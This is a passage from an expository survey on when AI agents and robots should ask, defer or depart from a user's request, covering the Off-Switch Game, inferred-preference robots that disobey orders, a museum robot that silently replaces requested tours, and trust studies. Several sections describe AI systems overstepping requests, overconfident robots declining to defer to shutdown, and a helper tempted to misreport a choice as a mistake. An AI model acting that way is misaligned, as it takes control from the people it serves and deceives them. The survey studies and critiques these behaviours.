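Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of moves, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, instead of choosing once between asking and acting. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements with other people to gain time. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the user, waits five minutes, then decides itself. Under HDA, it asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides only if there is still no answer. For Ben, a D move would be to hold a seat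 on the 8:10 until noon while he waits for Anna to call back.

To compare strategies, an agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely an answer is at each moment, how fast the loss from waiting grows, and how much loss a D move causes. The agent should eventually take the decision back if the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the amount by which the user's decision would be better than its own. If the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays the same from minute to minute, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely, because the case for waiting is as good after an hour as it was at the start. This doesn't apply to Ben's case, because seats sell out and the train eventually leaves.

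Extending a deadline to wait for an answer helps most when the chance of getting one is neither very high nor very low. If Anna nearly always replies within minutes, Ben gains little by holding a seat, and if she is on a long flight, the extra hour won't help. No single strategy is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations but an hour on a handheld device, so Friday had to change its strategy when its user left the office.

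A new version of Friday calculated the best strategy for each situation and could never postpone a meeting more than three times. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, when it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, agents made at least half of the postponements without human input. People and agents therefore shared the decisions, but these figures don't measure how many of the agents' decisions were right. Scerri and colleagues judge that the new version consistently made sensible decisions.

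Some users also wanted firm rules. They could forbid Friday to move a meeting into the lunch hour, for example, or require it to ask them in certain situations. Unlike a penalty in the model, such a rule applies no matter how confident the agent is. It makes sense when the user knows something the designer's estimates leave out, or doesn't trust the agent's confidence.

### Several helpers with one person to ask

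If Anna has ten helpers, she can give each one less attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that each lack one piece of information and share a person who is only sometimes available. Each agent can ask, work on the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer, or search for the answer in existing records. Searching would be a useful option for Ben too. Before he rings Anna about the 8:10, he could check her calendar to see whether someone is meeting her.

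Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has only about a 21% chance, because the answer is now less likely to be there. An agent with no other work to do should therefore ask after a certain number of failed searches. In one numerical example, it should ask at once if submitting a question is up to 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, but only after three failed searches if it is eight times as bad.

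Wang and colleagues prove that having more work left to do should sometimes make an agent ask for help sooner. The agent can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from it. In their example, adding one unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

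The order in which the person should answer questions also depends on all the questions waiting, so an agent that looks only at its own task can't work it out. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives whose answer is certainly not in the records, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because it will probably find the answer there.

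Wang and colleagues therefore propose a policy that includes in each question's cost the delay it causes to other tasks, estimated from pairs of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the minimum possible. The cost was 30.9% above the minimum for always asking and 43.1% above it for searching once before asking.

They also tried the policy with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored the other agents' questions. This average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same.

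The agents in this study never act on a guess, so they can ask but can't depart. Wang and colleagues suggest letting them act on a guess, at the risk of having to redo the work. This would introduce the small model's upper threshold, which would fall as the queue for the person's attention grew, because each question would mean a longer wait. Ben would then be right to change Anna's train without asking only on a busy day.

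### Why a machine might accept being overruled

A machine that weighs its orders in this way will sometimes disobey. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) recall a joke by the researchers Cohen and Levesque about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and twenty minutes later Willie explains that it intended to bring one but decided to do something else. The owner sends it back to the manufacturer. Slavkovik and colleagues think a machine that always obeys would also be of little use and possibly unsafe. But machines make mistakes too, so people should sometimes refuse to accept their disobedience.

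*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is a formal treatment of why a machine would let people switch it off. The robot's objective is to maximise a person's utility, but it has incomplete information about what that utility is. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The game belongs to a family called assistance games, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

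If the person is rational, the robot never does worse by waiting. The person stops the action exactly when it would do harm, and the robot doesn't want to do harm. It does strictly better by waiting if it thinks the action could turn out either way. In terms of Ben's choice, asking for free is worth more than the better of departing and complying by:

Δ = min{qG, (1 − q)L}

The first term is the benefit of a good departure that Ben would miss if he complied, and the second is the harm he would do if he departed. He should ask whenever Δ is greater than the loss from asking, which gives the same thresholds as before. At q = 0.5, for instance, the terms are 5 and 15, so Δ is 5. The loss from asking is 2, so he should ask. If Ben is certain either way, Δ is 0 and he gains nothing from her answer.

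The result depends on the person's judgement. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch, because the car knows what it has to do and the toddler doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a person who sometimes makes the wrong decision, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting is:

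Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have chosen. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's real value. A robot that is very certain, or that deals with a very erratic person, will prefer not to wait.

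An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and a designer could make it defer more by making it less certain. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

Later work examined the assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first determines the action's value and the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. In another reply, a group including three of the original four researchers asked how the robot would learn what the person wants.

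### When inferring preferences beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots. At each step, a person orders an action. One robot always carries it out. The other estimates the person's preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that best fits that estimate, even if she ordered a different one. The person knows what she wants but makes mistakes, and the worse a mistake would be, the less likely she is to make it.

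The second robot can do better because it combines evidence from many orders. Suppose Anna has asked Ben for dozens of trains, nearly always ones that arrive well before her meeting. Then she asks for one that leaves her two minutes to change platforms. Her latest request is some evidence that she wants that train, but the earlier ones suggest that she has misread the timetable.

Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward a robot gains by not simply obeying. Their main theorem is that the best possible robot acts on the average of the preferences it considers possible, weighted by their probability, and that its expected advantage is never negative. This is because obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. The advantage is zero throughout only if the best robot always obeys, and they also prove that this happens exactly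 when the person never makes mistakes. As the robot learns, its advantage approaches the maximum, and it ends up obeying only the orders that are right.

In simulations illustrating this, the robot chose between ten actions, each described by ten features that mattered to the person. The robot's advantage rose over time, and its obedience fell. People who made more mistakes gained more from the robot in the end, but the robot took longer to learn their preferences because their orders were less informative.

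All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. If the model leaves out something she cares about, her sensible orders can look like mistakes. Suppose Ben knows that Anna cares about price, speed and arrival time, but not that she cares who is meeting her. When she asks for a slower and more expensive train because Carla will be on the platform, he concludes that she has made a mistake and books a faster, cheaper one. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues call this outcome "rebellion regret".

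Superfluous features, meaning things the person didn't care about, did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, because it could find more possible reasons for her orders, but it still did better than a robot that obeyed blindly. So if Ben is unsure whether something matters to Anna, he should assume that it might.

The way the robot estimates preferences also affects how readily it obeys. One simple method, maximum likelihood, picks the preferences that would make the orders so far most probable. After a single order, it picks preferences that make that order right, if the robot's model includes any, so the robot obeys. Suppose a coffee robot's model assumes that people always prefer either more coffee or less. Some preferences make a large coffee best and others a small one, but none make a medium best, so the robot won't bring a medium even if the customer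 orders it. The theoretically best robot starts with expectations about what people want, and these can lead it to disobey a reasonable first order.

Maximum likelihood also ranks the actions the same way even if the robot misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. The error changes only its estimate of how strongly she feels. With the theoretically best robot, the same error can change the ranking too. A designer who doubts the model may therefore prefer the simpler method, maximum likelihood, even though it is worse when the model is exactly right.

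The same method can test whether the robot's model is missing features. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. If the model is good, it should find that it nearly always would have. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

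The test can only detect features that influence orders during the trial period. In the simulations, every feature varied at every step, so a missing one soon became noticeable. But Carla may meet Anna only once a year, so Ben could follow ten requests that all fit his understanding of Carla's preferences and still put her on the wrong train on the eleventh.

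## A museum robot that changes the visitor's request

A helper who knows too little about someone can mistake a sensible request for an error, as Ben does when nobody has told him that Carla meets Anna's train. Cantucci and Falcone's museum robot runs this risk with every visitor, because it talks to a stranger about art for a few minutes and then may show her something other than what she asked for. The robot is a Nao, a small humanoid that can hold a simple conversation. The museum is virtual, so visitors see the works on a screen, and the robot can read the descriptions aloud.

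### How the robot chooses a tour

The robot stores beliefs about its surroundings, the visitor and the museum's curators. It asks the visitor which artistic period she likes best, which periods don't interest her, and how much detail she wants about each work. It then attributes further beliefs and goals to her based on her answers. If she names Impressionism, for example, it assumes that she would rather see other modern art than ancient art. It bases these assumptions on the art historian Giulio Carlo Argan's division of art into periods and broader categories.

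The robot has a model of the curators' views before any visitor arrives. In the 2022 pilot study, this model consists of two judgements about each period. The first is the period's relevance (high, medium or low), which depends on how original its works are and how much they influenced the history of art. The second is how much detail a visitor needs to understand the works. Cantucci and Falcone describe the choice of tour as a negotiation inside the robot between the visitor's goals and the curators'. In practice, the robot checks six conditions in order and stops at the first that holds.

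| Condition | What must be true | What the visitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Her favourite period has high relevance, and the curators' level of detail matches hers | Her period, as requested |
| C2 | Her favourite period has high relevance, but the levels of detail differ | Her period, with the curators' level of detail |
| C3 | Another period in the same category has high relevance and her level of detail | That other period |
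| C4 | Another period in the same category has high relevance but a different level of detail | That other period, with the curators' level of detail |
| C5 | A period in a neighbouring category has the next level of relevance after that of her favourite | That other period |
| C6 | None of the above | A random period that she hasn't ruled out |

One participant in the pilot asked for Cubism with a medium level of detail and got Surrealism at the same level. The curators evidently hadn't rated Cubism highly, since the robot would otherwise have shown it under C1 or C2. The robot then looked for something better in the same category, modern art. Surrealism fits C3 if it had high relevance and came with the right level of detail. If this visitor had wanted a high level of detail, the robot could still have chosen Surrealism under C4. If the visitor had ruled out every highly rated modern period,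 the robot would have looked in the neighbouring categories and, if that failed, picked something at random.

The visitor seems to have less say than the word "negotiation" suggests. She can veto periods, but the curators' rating decides whether she sees the one she asked for. The robot has no information about how much she wants to see Cubism, so it gives the same answer to someone who has loved it for thirty years as to someone who picked it from a menu.

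The last condition is particularly odd, because the procedure removes the visitor's favourite period from the list of candidates along with the periods she dislikes. If the robot finds nothing better than Cubism, it shows her a random period, although the obvious fallback would be to help literally and show her Cubism.

The printed algorithm also differs from its description. It checks the candidates in order and takes the first that meets C3, C4 or C5. It can therefore choose a period from a neighbouring category over a highly rated modern period that comes later in the list.

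The robot also never asks the visitor whether she would accept a change. Asking Anna about a coach means interrupting her work, but the museum robot is already talking to the visitor and could ask in a few seconds, "Our Cubist collection is small. Would you like to see the Surrealists instead?" When asking is this easy, a helper needs to be very sure of its choice before it goes ahead without asking.

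### What the first 26 visitors thought

In a pilot, Cantucci and Falcone tried the robot on 26 people. They classed the help as literal for the 11 who saw the period they had named, and as critical for the 15 who saw a different one. Four of the 11 got a different level of detail from the one they had requested, under C2, so only seven of the 26 got exactly what they asked for.

After the tour, the robot asked visitors how satisfied they were with its recommendation, given the period they had chosen. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction averaged 4.36 under literal help and 3.00 under critical help. The gap is large for this scale and would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01).

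Cantucci and Falcone nevertheless report that 73.3% of those who received critical help evaluated it positively. This figure counts the four people who gave the middle mark, 3, as positive. Seven of the 15 (47%) gave a 4 or a 5, and four gave the lowest possible mark, so opinion was divided even though the average was 3.

A second 2022 paper by the same pair, *Collaborative Autonomy*, reports the same pilot, in which 15 of the 26 people received critical help, so the two papers together offer evidence from only 26 people. Cantucci and Falcone told the journal's reviewers that the paper was a revised and extended version of the earlier one. The tables of answers match person by person, except for one mark for the length of a visit, and both papers use the visitor numbers 4 and 5 twice.

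A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the robot didn't assign the two kinds of help at random. Anyone who named a highly rated period got literal help, and everyone else got critical help. The first group included people who like sixteenth-century Italian painting and Gothic art, and the second included everyone who named Cubism or Impressionism. These groups may differ in how they rate tours in general. More importantly, nobody knows how the second group would have rated the tours they asked for. If the curators were right about the museum's Cubist works, a Cubist tour might have disappointed the visitors who wanted one too.

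The survey also asked about the quality of the artworks, but Cantucci and Falcone didn't analyse the answers because they had included the question mainly to get people thinking about the tour. The published ratings average 3.91 under literal help and 3.87 under critical help, so the two groups liked the artworks about equally and differed only on whether the robot should have recommended them. One person who asked for Baroque art and was shown fifteenth-century painting gave the artworks a 5 and the recommendation a 1.

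Part of the dissatisfaction may have come from the level of detail. Four of the 15 people who got a different period also got less detail than they had requested. They gave the recommendation an average mark of 1.75, compared with 3.45 from the other 11, and gave three of the four lowest marks. At the lowest level of detail, the museum leaves out the longer description of each work. Someone who asks for Futurism and gets Romanticism without much explanation misses the art she likes and has little to help her appreciate what she sees instead. Four people are far too few to establish this, but a designer could easily test it by changing the period and the detail separately.

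Some visitors in the critical-help group may not have seen something the curators thought more important. One visitor asked for Romanticism and got Symbolism, which suggests that Romanticism didn't have high relevance. Yet three others, who had asked for Impressionism, Art Nouveau and Futurism, got Romanticism. Cantucci and Falcone put Impressionism and Romanticism in the same category. If Romanticism didn't have high relevance, their rules allowed the visitor who asked for Impressionism to get it only by the random draw, unless the ratings changed between visitors. A random choice hardly counts as critical help, because it isn't based on the visitor or the art.

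Whether this was critical help depends on what the participants thought they were asking for. According to the first paper, each participant knew that the robot would choose the most suitable tour. If so, they had delegated the choice and named a favourite period only to help the robot make it. Choosing Surrealism for a Cubism lover would then fall within the task, as booking the 8:10 does when Anna asks only to be in Milan by 12:30. But most participants had apparently expected to see the period they named, since their average surprise was 4.1 out of 5 when the period changed and 1.3 when it didn't.

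### Explaining the change afterwards

When they first rated their tour, none of the 26 participants knew why the robot had chosen it. After the survey, the robot explained its reasons, including the curators' part in the decision, and offered each person a chance to answer again. Only six did. The three who had received literal help did not change their satisfaction ratings. Of the three who had received critical help, one stayed at 4, one went from 3 to 4, and one, who had asked for Impressionism and got Expressionism, went from 1 to 4.

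Cantucci and Falcone infer that satisfaction would have been higher if everyone had answered again. The data can't support that, because people whose opinion had changed had more reason to repeat the survey, and those who were still annoyed may have left. The jump from 1 to 4 suggests that an explanation can matter a great deal to someone who sees no sense in the robot's choice, but it is one person's answer, given to the robot that had just explained its choice.

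An explanation after the tour also comes too late for the visitor to choose. She may agree that Expressionism was a good idea, but she has already spent the time on it. If she had heard the same reasons before the tour, she could have turned the suggestion down.

### Giving the same visitors both kinds of help

The experiment in *Redefining User Expectations* avoids the pilot's worst problem by giving everyone both kinds of help. Its 84 participants were visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome, who met the robot in a separate room after seeing the real exhibitions. Each took two virtual tours, one with literal help and one with critical help, and rated each tour right after it. The order varied from person to person. A workshop paper by Cantucci and colleagues describes the same experiment with the same visitors.

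The robot's method had changed since the pilot. For literal help, it showed the most relevant works from the visitor's favourite period. For critical help, it also considered works from other periods, and weighed their relevance against how crowded their rooms were. It had asked each visitor how much crowding she could tolerate. The program simulated crowds by obscuring parts of the pictures, as if other people were standing in front of them, and playing background noise over the robot's voice.

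| Average rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| The robot's choice, given the visitor's stated tastes (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

When the robot gave critical help, visitors rated the tour about a third of a point higher but rated the robot's choice about a third of a point lower. Cantucci and colleagues had expected critical help to raise both ratings. They suggest that help beyond the request can cause misunderstanding and doubt even when people like the result, as the theory of collaborative conflict would predict.

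But the wording of the second question may explain much of the lower rating. Visitors rated how satisfied they were with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits" they had described at the start. A tour made up entirely of a visitor's favourite period matches those habits better than a mixed one, so a visitor could give the mixed tour a lower mark without minding that the robot had taken the initiative. Finding out whether visitors resent the initiative would require asking them whether the robot should have made the change.

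The higher rating for the tour also needs careful interpretation, because the robot took crowding into account only when it gave critical help. Visitors on the literal tours probably had more noise and a worse view of the exhibits. If so, some of the improvement came from avoiding a nuisance that the experimenters had added. The result is a fair demonstration of what critical help can do in a crowded museum, but it is weak evidence about whether people enjoy seeing other periods. A literal tour that also avoided crowded rooms would have separated the effect of crowding from the effect of showing other periods.

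The effect on tour ratings appeared only among visitors who had the critical tour first. They rated it clearly higher than the literal tour that followed (p < 0.001). Visitors who had the literal tour first showed no detectable difference (p = 1.00). The discussion nonetheless describes the result as independent of order, which contradicts the paper's own analysis. The analysis did find that order had no detectable effect on ratings averaged over both tours (p = 0.91).

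The preference for critical help could be real even though it depends on the order of the tours. Suppose people enjoy the critical tour 0.35 points more, but enjoy whichever tour comes second 0.35 points less, because they are tired or the robot is no longer new. Those who start with the critical tour will then rate it 0.70 points above the literal one. For those who start with the literal tour, the two effects cancel out. The average advantage is 0.35, as in the experiment, which is exactly how much more people enjoy the critical tour in this example.

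A less favourable explanation may be that visitors are happy with a tour of a single period unless they have already taken a varied one, which makes it seem dull. Critical help would then offer little to an ordinary visitor, who takes only one tour. But visitors who had the critical tour first should then have given lower ratings overall, and they apparently didn't, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. Comparing only the first tours would be a better test, because visitors would have no earlier tour to compare them with.

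### When the helper already knows the goal

The museum robot has to guess what a stranger will enjoy. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) gave a Nao robot a much simpler problem. In their online experiment, 373 people used a web page to instruct the robot, one move at a time, to build a tower of four coloured blocks, and watched videos of it carrying out each instruction. The page displayed the finished tower, so the person's goal was clear.

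The robot gave either literal help, moving only the block the person had chosen, or over-help, moving the next block as well. It also varied in competence (it either completed the tower or failed) and in personality. The agreeable version stood up, gestured and said how much it enjoyed working together, while the disagreeable one stayed seated and complained of boredom. Each person saw only one of the eight combinations.

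Competence had the largest effect on trust. People rated their trust in the robot's abilities at 4.61 out of 6 when it completed the tower and 2.96 when it failed. Over-help had no significant effect on its own. It raised trust slightly when the robot was competent, from 4.45 to 4.77, and had no detectable effect when it wasn't. The evidence that the effect of over-help depends on competence is fairly weak (p = 0.039), but the pattern makes sense, because a correct unrequested move saves time and a wrong one gives the person another mistake to deal with.

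Cantucci and colleagues also asked how much of the next tower people would leave to the robot. They describe the scale as running from 1 (leaving everything to the robot) to 5 (guiding its every move), but they interpret higher scores as more delegation, so they presumably reversed it. If so, people delegated more to an agreeable, competent robot when it had over-helped (4.15) than when it had only followed instructions (3.27). When the agreeable robot was incompetent, over-help reduced delegation from 3.03 to 2.16. Over-help made no significant difference with the disagreeable robot, whether it was competent or not.

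Over-help seems to make people respond more strongly to competence. Competence made a difference of about a quarter of a point between the two agreeable robots that only followed instructions, and two points between those that over-helped. A robot that shows initiative gives people more evidence, good or bad, of what it would do on its own.

Affection for the robot, as opposed to confidence in its abilities, didn't predict how much people delegated to it. People felt more affection for the agreeable robot, but the effect of over-help on affection is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its text says over-help increased affection for the disagreeable robot, while the labels on the averages imply the opposite.

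These findings don't transfer easily to the museum. The tower robot had the goal and did what the person was about to ask for, so it never changed the request. The museum robot replaced one period with another based on a guess about taste. Its competence is also harder for a visitor to judge, because there is no finished result, like the tower, to show whether Surrealism was the right choice.

### Whether a change for the curators' sake is help

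Unlike Ben, who works only for Anna, the pilot robot represents the curators as well as the visitor. Cantucci and Falcone call it a mediator and assume that the curators usually want what is good for the visitor. For instance, the curators may want to direct her to an important collection she has never heard of and can't yet appreciate.

When Ben chose a coach for the loyalty points, it was unclear whether he was acting on Anna's goal. The same doubt arises when the other goal belongs to a third party. Suppose Anna's company gets a discount from a coach operator and has told Ben to use that operator whenever he can. The 9:00 train is running on time, but he books her on a coach that also arrives by 12:30. He has adopted both Anna's goal of reaching Milan and the company's goal of saving money, but only the company's goal explains why he chose the coach over the train.

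Whether the robot is helping the visitor when it uses the curators' rating depends on why they gave it. They may rate Surrealism highly because people who see those rooms tend to leave delighted. The rating is then evidence about what the visitor will enjoy, and a robot that uses it is helping her, much as Ben helps Anna when he consults a colleague who knows the trains. But if they rate it highly because the museum has just spent a lot of money on the Surrealist wing and wants people to see it, the robot is serving the museum, even if the visitor enjoys her afternoon.

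One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the robot would still recommend the change if the curators had no stake in it. The pilot's official criteria for the rating, originality and influence on art history, fall somewhere in between. They aren't selfish, but they don't measure enjoyment either. A visitor who wants to learn about art might appreciate them, but they are no use to someone who wants to spend twenty minutes with pictures she already loves. The robot doesn't ask visitors which they want.

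A museum owns its robot and may decide what to offer. If it prefers not to show its minor Cubist works, the robot can't give literal help, and suggesting the Surrealists is the next best thing. But in the pilot, the Cubist tour existed and the robot withheld it without telling the visitor. It could have said, "The curators recommend the Surrealists, but you can see the Cubists if you prefer." That would have served the museum almost as well, and the motive would have mattered less, because the visitor could have taken the curators' interest into account and decided for herself.

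The experiment with 84 visitors doesn't test whether people accept changes made for a third party. Its robot still favoured relevant works, but the paper doesn't mention the curators' goals, and the crowding limit came from the visitor's own answer. If a visitor says she dislikes crowds and the robot steers her to a quieter room, it is acting on her own preference, even if she hadn't connected that preference with her request. The visitors' preference for the critical tour is therefore evidence about help based on what they had told the robot. Only the robot in the pilot weighed the curators' goals as such, and in that study the recommendation scored lower.

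## How people react to help they did not ask for

The museum's visitors liked the changed tour more but liked the robot's choosing it less, so asking only whether people welcome unrequested help isn't enough to describe their reaction. Suppose Ben books Anna on a coach without asking, and she reaches Milan at 12:20. The result is good, but her trust in Ben, her sense of control over the trip, and her willingness to let him book again next month can each rise or fall separately. She might trust him completely, dislike being managed, and still let him book because she has slides to finish.

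### A robot that fetches a different box

Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, ran four online experiments in which people played a game with an on-screen robot. The player chose a box for the robot to collect, and each box was worth a certain number of points. The experimenters described some robots as autonomous, and these could disobey. A helpful robot disobeyed to get the player a better outcome, while a same-outcome robot disobeyed without changing the outcome. If the player cared only about points, both robots gave critical help.

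The players then took part in a trust game. In this game, a player usually decides how much money to give a partner, who may keep it all or return some. The game measures trust by how much people will risk, which is often more informative than a rating.

Players generally trusted the helpful robot more than the same-outcome robot. Both robots disobeyed, so the difference in trust must come from what the disobedience achieved. In his summary, *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Woźniak adds that players felt less in control the more independently a robot acted, but their trust did not simply decline along with their sense of control.

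In the third and fourth experiments, some robots disobeyed to win extra points and others to avoid losing points. The exception was the robots that avoided losses unreliably, which participants trusted no more than the same-outcome robot. This may be because a helper who prevents some losses takes on part of the blame for the rest. If Ben always books exactly what Anna asks for, a late train is the railway's fault, but once he has rerouted her around three delays, she may well ask why he didn't foresee the fourth.

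Players' sense of control followed a different pattern. In the first two experiments, which also included a robot that always obeyed and one that acted at random, players felt more in control with the same-outcome robot than with the helpful one. In the last two experiments, which left out the obedient and random robots, they felt more in control with the helpful one. Perhaps people who have just used an obedient robot judge control by how closely the outcome matches their order, while people who have used only disobedient robots judge it by how well they are doing. Whatever the reason, ratings of control seem to depend on which other robots people can compare a robot with, so it is risky to compare these ratings across studies.

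### Trust and control in the same player

Woźniak and colleagues conclude that trust was unrelated to felt control. The correlations in their paper's *Supplementary Materials S3* mostly support this. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The p-values imply that each experiment had about 40 players, so a correlation between roughly −0.31 and 0.31 could easily be chance.

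| Correlation between felt control and trust | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that disobeyed for a better outcome | 0.07 | −0.04 | | |
| Robot that disobeyed for extra gains | | | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Robot that disobeyed to avoid losses | | | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Robot that disobeyed for the same outcome | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The same-outcome robot is a partial exception. All four of its correlations are positive, and two are hard to attribute to chance. This may be because a player who gets no benefit from the robot's disobedience has little to judge the robot by except how much say it leaves them. If so, a helper who changes the means for no visible gain risks a worse reaction from a principal who likes to be in charge.

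The supplement also shows that players who felt more in control with the gain-seeking robot usually felt more in control with the loss-avoiding one too (correlations of 0.85 in the third experiment and 0.82 in the fourth). But trust in one robot did not predict trust in the other (0.05 and −0.01). Felt control therefore seems to depend heavily on the person, or on how that person uses a rating scale, while trust seems to depend on the particular robot. The trust correlations could also be low simply because the trust game measures trust only roughly.

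### Two opinions that average to none

Players disagreed sharply about the helpful robots. Their ratings of how cooperative the robots were, and of how much they felt they had acted together with them, had two peaks.

An average hides this split. If 20 players rate a robot's cooperativeness at 2 out of 7 and another 20 rate it at 6, the average is 4, the same as for a robot that all 40 players find mediocre. The mediocre robot needs to give better help, but the divisive one needs to find out which players want its help, since improving the help might do little for the half who don't want any. The museum pilot's average for critical help hid a similar split.

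Some of the disagreement may come from players misreading the scale. In the first experiment, players who rated the helpful robot as more competitive rated the random robot as much less competitive (a correlation of −0.78), as one would expect if some of them had read the scale backwards. But in the second experiment, players who rated the helpful robot as more competitive also trusted it less in the trust game (−0.39), and the same was true of both kinds of helpful robot in the third (−0.33). Misreading the scale wouldn't affect how people play that game, so at least part of the disagreement is probably real.

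A robot can seem competitive even when it wins points for the player, because rejecting the player's choice and then doing better also shows that the choice was poor. Ben does the same to Anna when he replaces her train. She would have invited the criticism if she had asked him to check her plan, but by correcting it unasked, he implies that she needed correcting. He also takes away her chance to notice the problem herself.

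This helps to explain why Anna may not welcome even a correct change to her request if she hasn't authorised it. Asking first makes the change less unwelcome but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the question also suggests some doubt. The reason Ben gives probably matters more. If the railway announced the track works an hour ago, Anna could not have known, and his correction doesn't reflect badly on anyone. If the notice has been on the booking page for three weeks, "Did you see the track works?" is a more awkward message to send, even if it is useful.

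### Offers that seem too generous

People may also suspect that a helper wants something. Psychologists use the term "phantom costs" for the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too good and is not explained well enough.

*Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) studied how 292 Americans reacted to an offer they had not asked for. Each read a story about going for a walk during a break and meeting either a person or a Nao robot, the model that guided visitors in the museum studies. The stranger was carrying cookies, said they were left over from a meal with friends, and offered one. In half of the stories, the stranger also offered to pay the participant two dollars to eat it. Participants decided whether they would eat the cookie, then rated the stranger's intentions and trustworthiness, and how plausible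 the story about friends was.

Participants rated the story's plausibility at 5.45 out of 7 when a person told it and 2.75 when the robot did. The difference is not surprising, because the robot, a Nao, can't eat. Participants who found the story more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the stranger more and were more likely to take the cookie. Plausibility affected suspicion more when the offer included money. Lebrun and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if it is good enough to justify the offer, and plausible if it is believable coming from whoever gives it. For example, having leftover cookies is a sufficient reason to offer someone a cookie, but not to pay them to eat it.

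Lebrun and colleagues' results do not establish that a plausible explanation removed the suspicion, because everyone heard the same explanation. Participants also rated its plausibility only after they had decided about the cookie and judged the stranger's motives. Someone who had already refused a cookie from a stranger they found suspicious might well have then called the story unlikely. Testing whether plausibility reduces suspicion would require giving the robot a better story, for example that a bakery had sent it out with free samples.

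Lebrun and colleagues also report that participants were more likely to accept cookies from the robot once the analysis accounted for plausibility. The estimate is enormous (11.75 on a logarithmic scale), probably because it describes an explanation with a plausibility of 0, on a scale that starts at 1. It's best not to conclude from this result that people prefer to accept cookies from robots.

The two-dollar offer is only partly comparable to over-help. Ben isn't a stranger, and Anna has already asked him for something, so she has an obvious explanation for his help. The two-dollar payment also depends on the recipient accepting, which suggests that the person offering it gains from that. A closer parallel would be Ben offering Anna 20 euros to take the coach. She would wonder what was wrong with the coach or what he was getting out of it, and her suspicion would be justified if he collected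 loyalty points with the operator.

An ordinary extra, such as a taxi from the station, doesn't reward Anna for accepting anything, so it needs less explanation. But the suspicion could arise whenever the help is out of proportion to the reason for it. "I had the booking page open anyway" is a good reason for adding a taxi but a poor one for spending a Sunday reorganising her whole month of travel. The reason also has to be plausible for the helper who gives it, since nobody would believe a booking program that said it happened to be passing the station.

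### Explaining a choice and explaining a mistake

When unrequested help goes wrong, the helper has to explain why. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared two explanations in a computer simulation of a military mission. A partner, either a virtual human or a robot, led participants and warned them of danger. After participants ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

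Kox and colleagues measured three aspects of trustworthiness: ability, benevolence (whether the partner cares about the participant's welfare) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles the participant accepts). Admitting the mistake repaired all three, while explaining the choice repaired only ability. Whether the partner was human or robotic made no difference.

Departing from a request is a choice, so a helper who does it may be harder to forgive than one who makes a mistake. Suppose Ben's coach arrives an hour late. If he says that he misread the timetable, Anna may forgive him. If he says that he knew the coach was often late but thought the saving was worth it, she learns that he was willing to risk her meeting. A helper who wants forgiveness therefore has a motive to present a choice as a mistake. If Ben did that, Anna would check his timetables when she needed to tell him how much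 the meeting matters.

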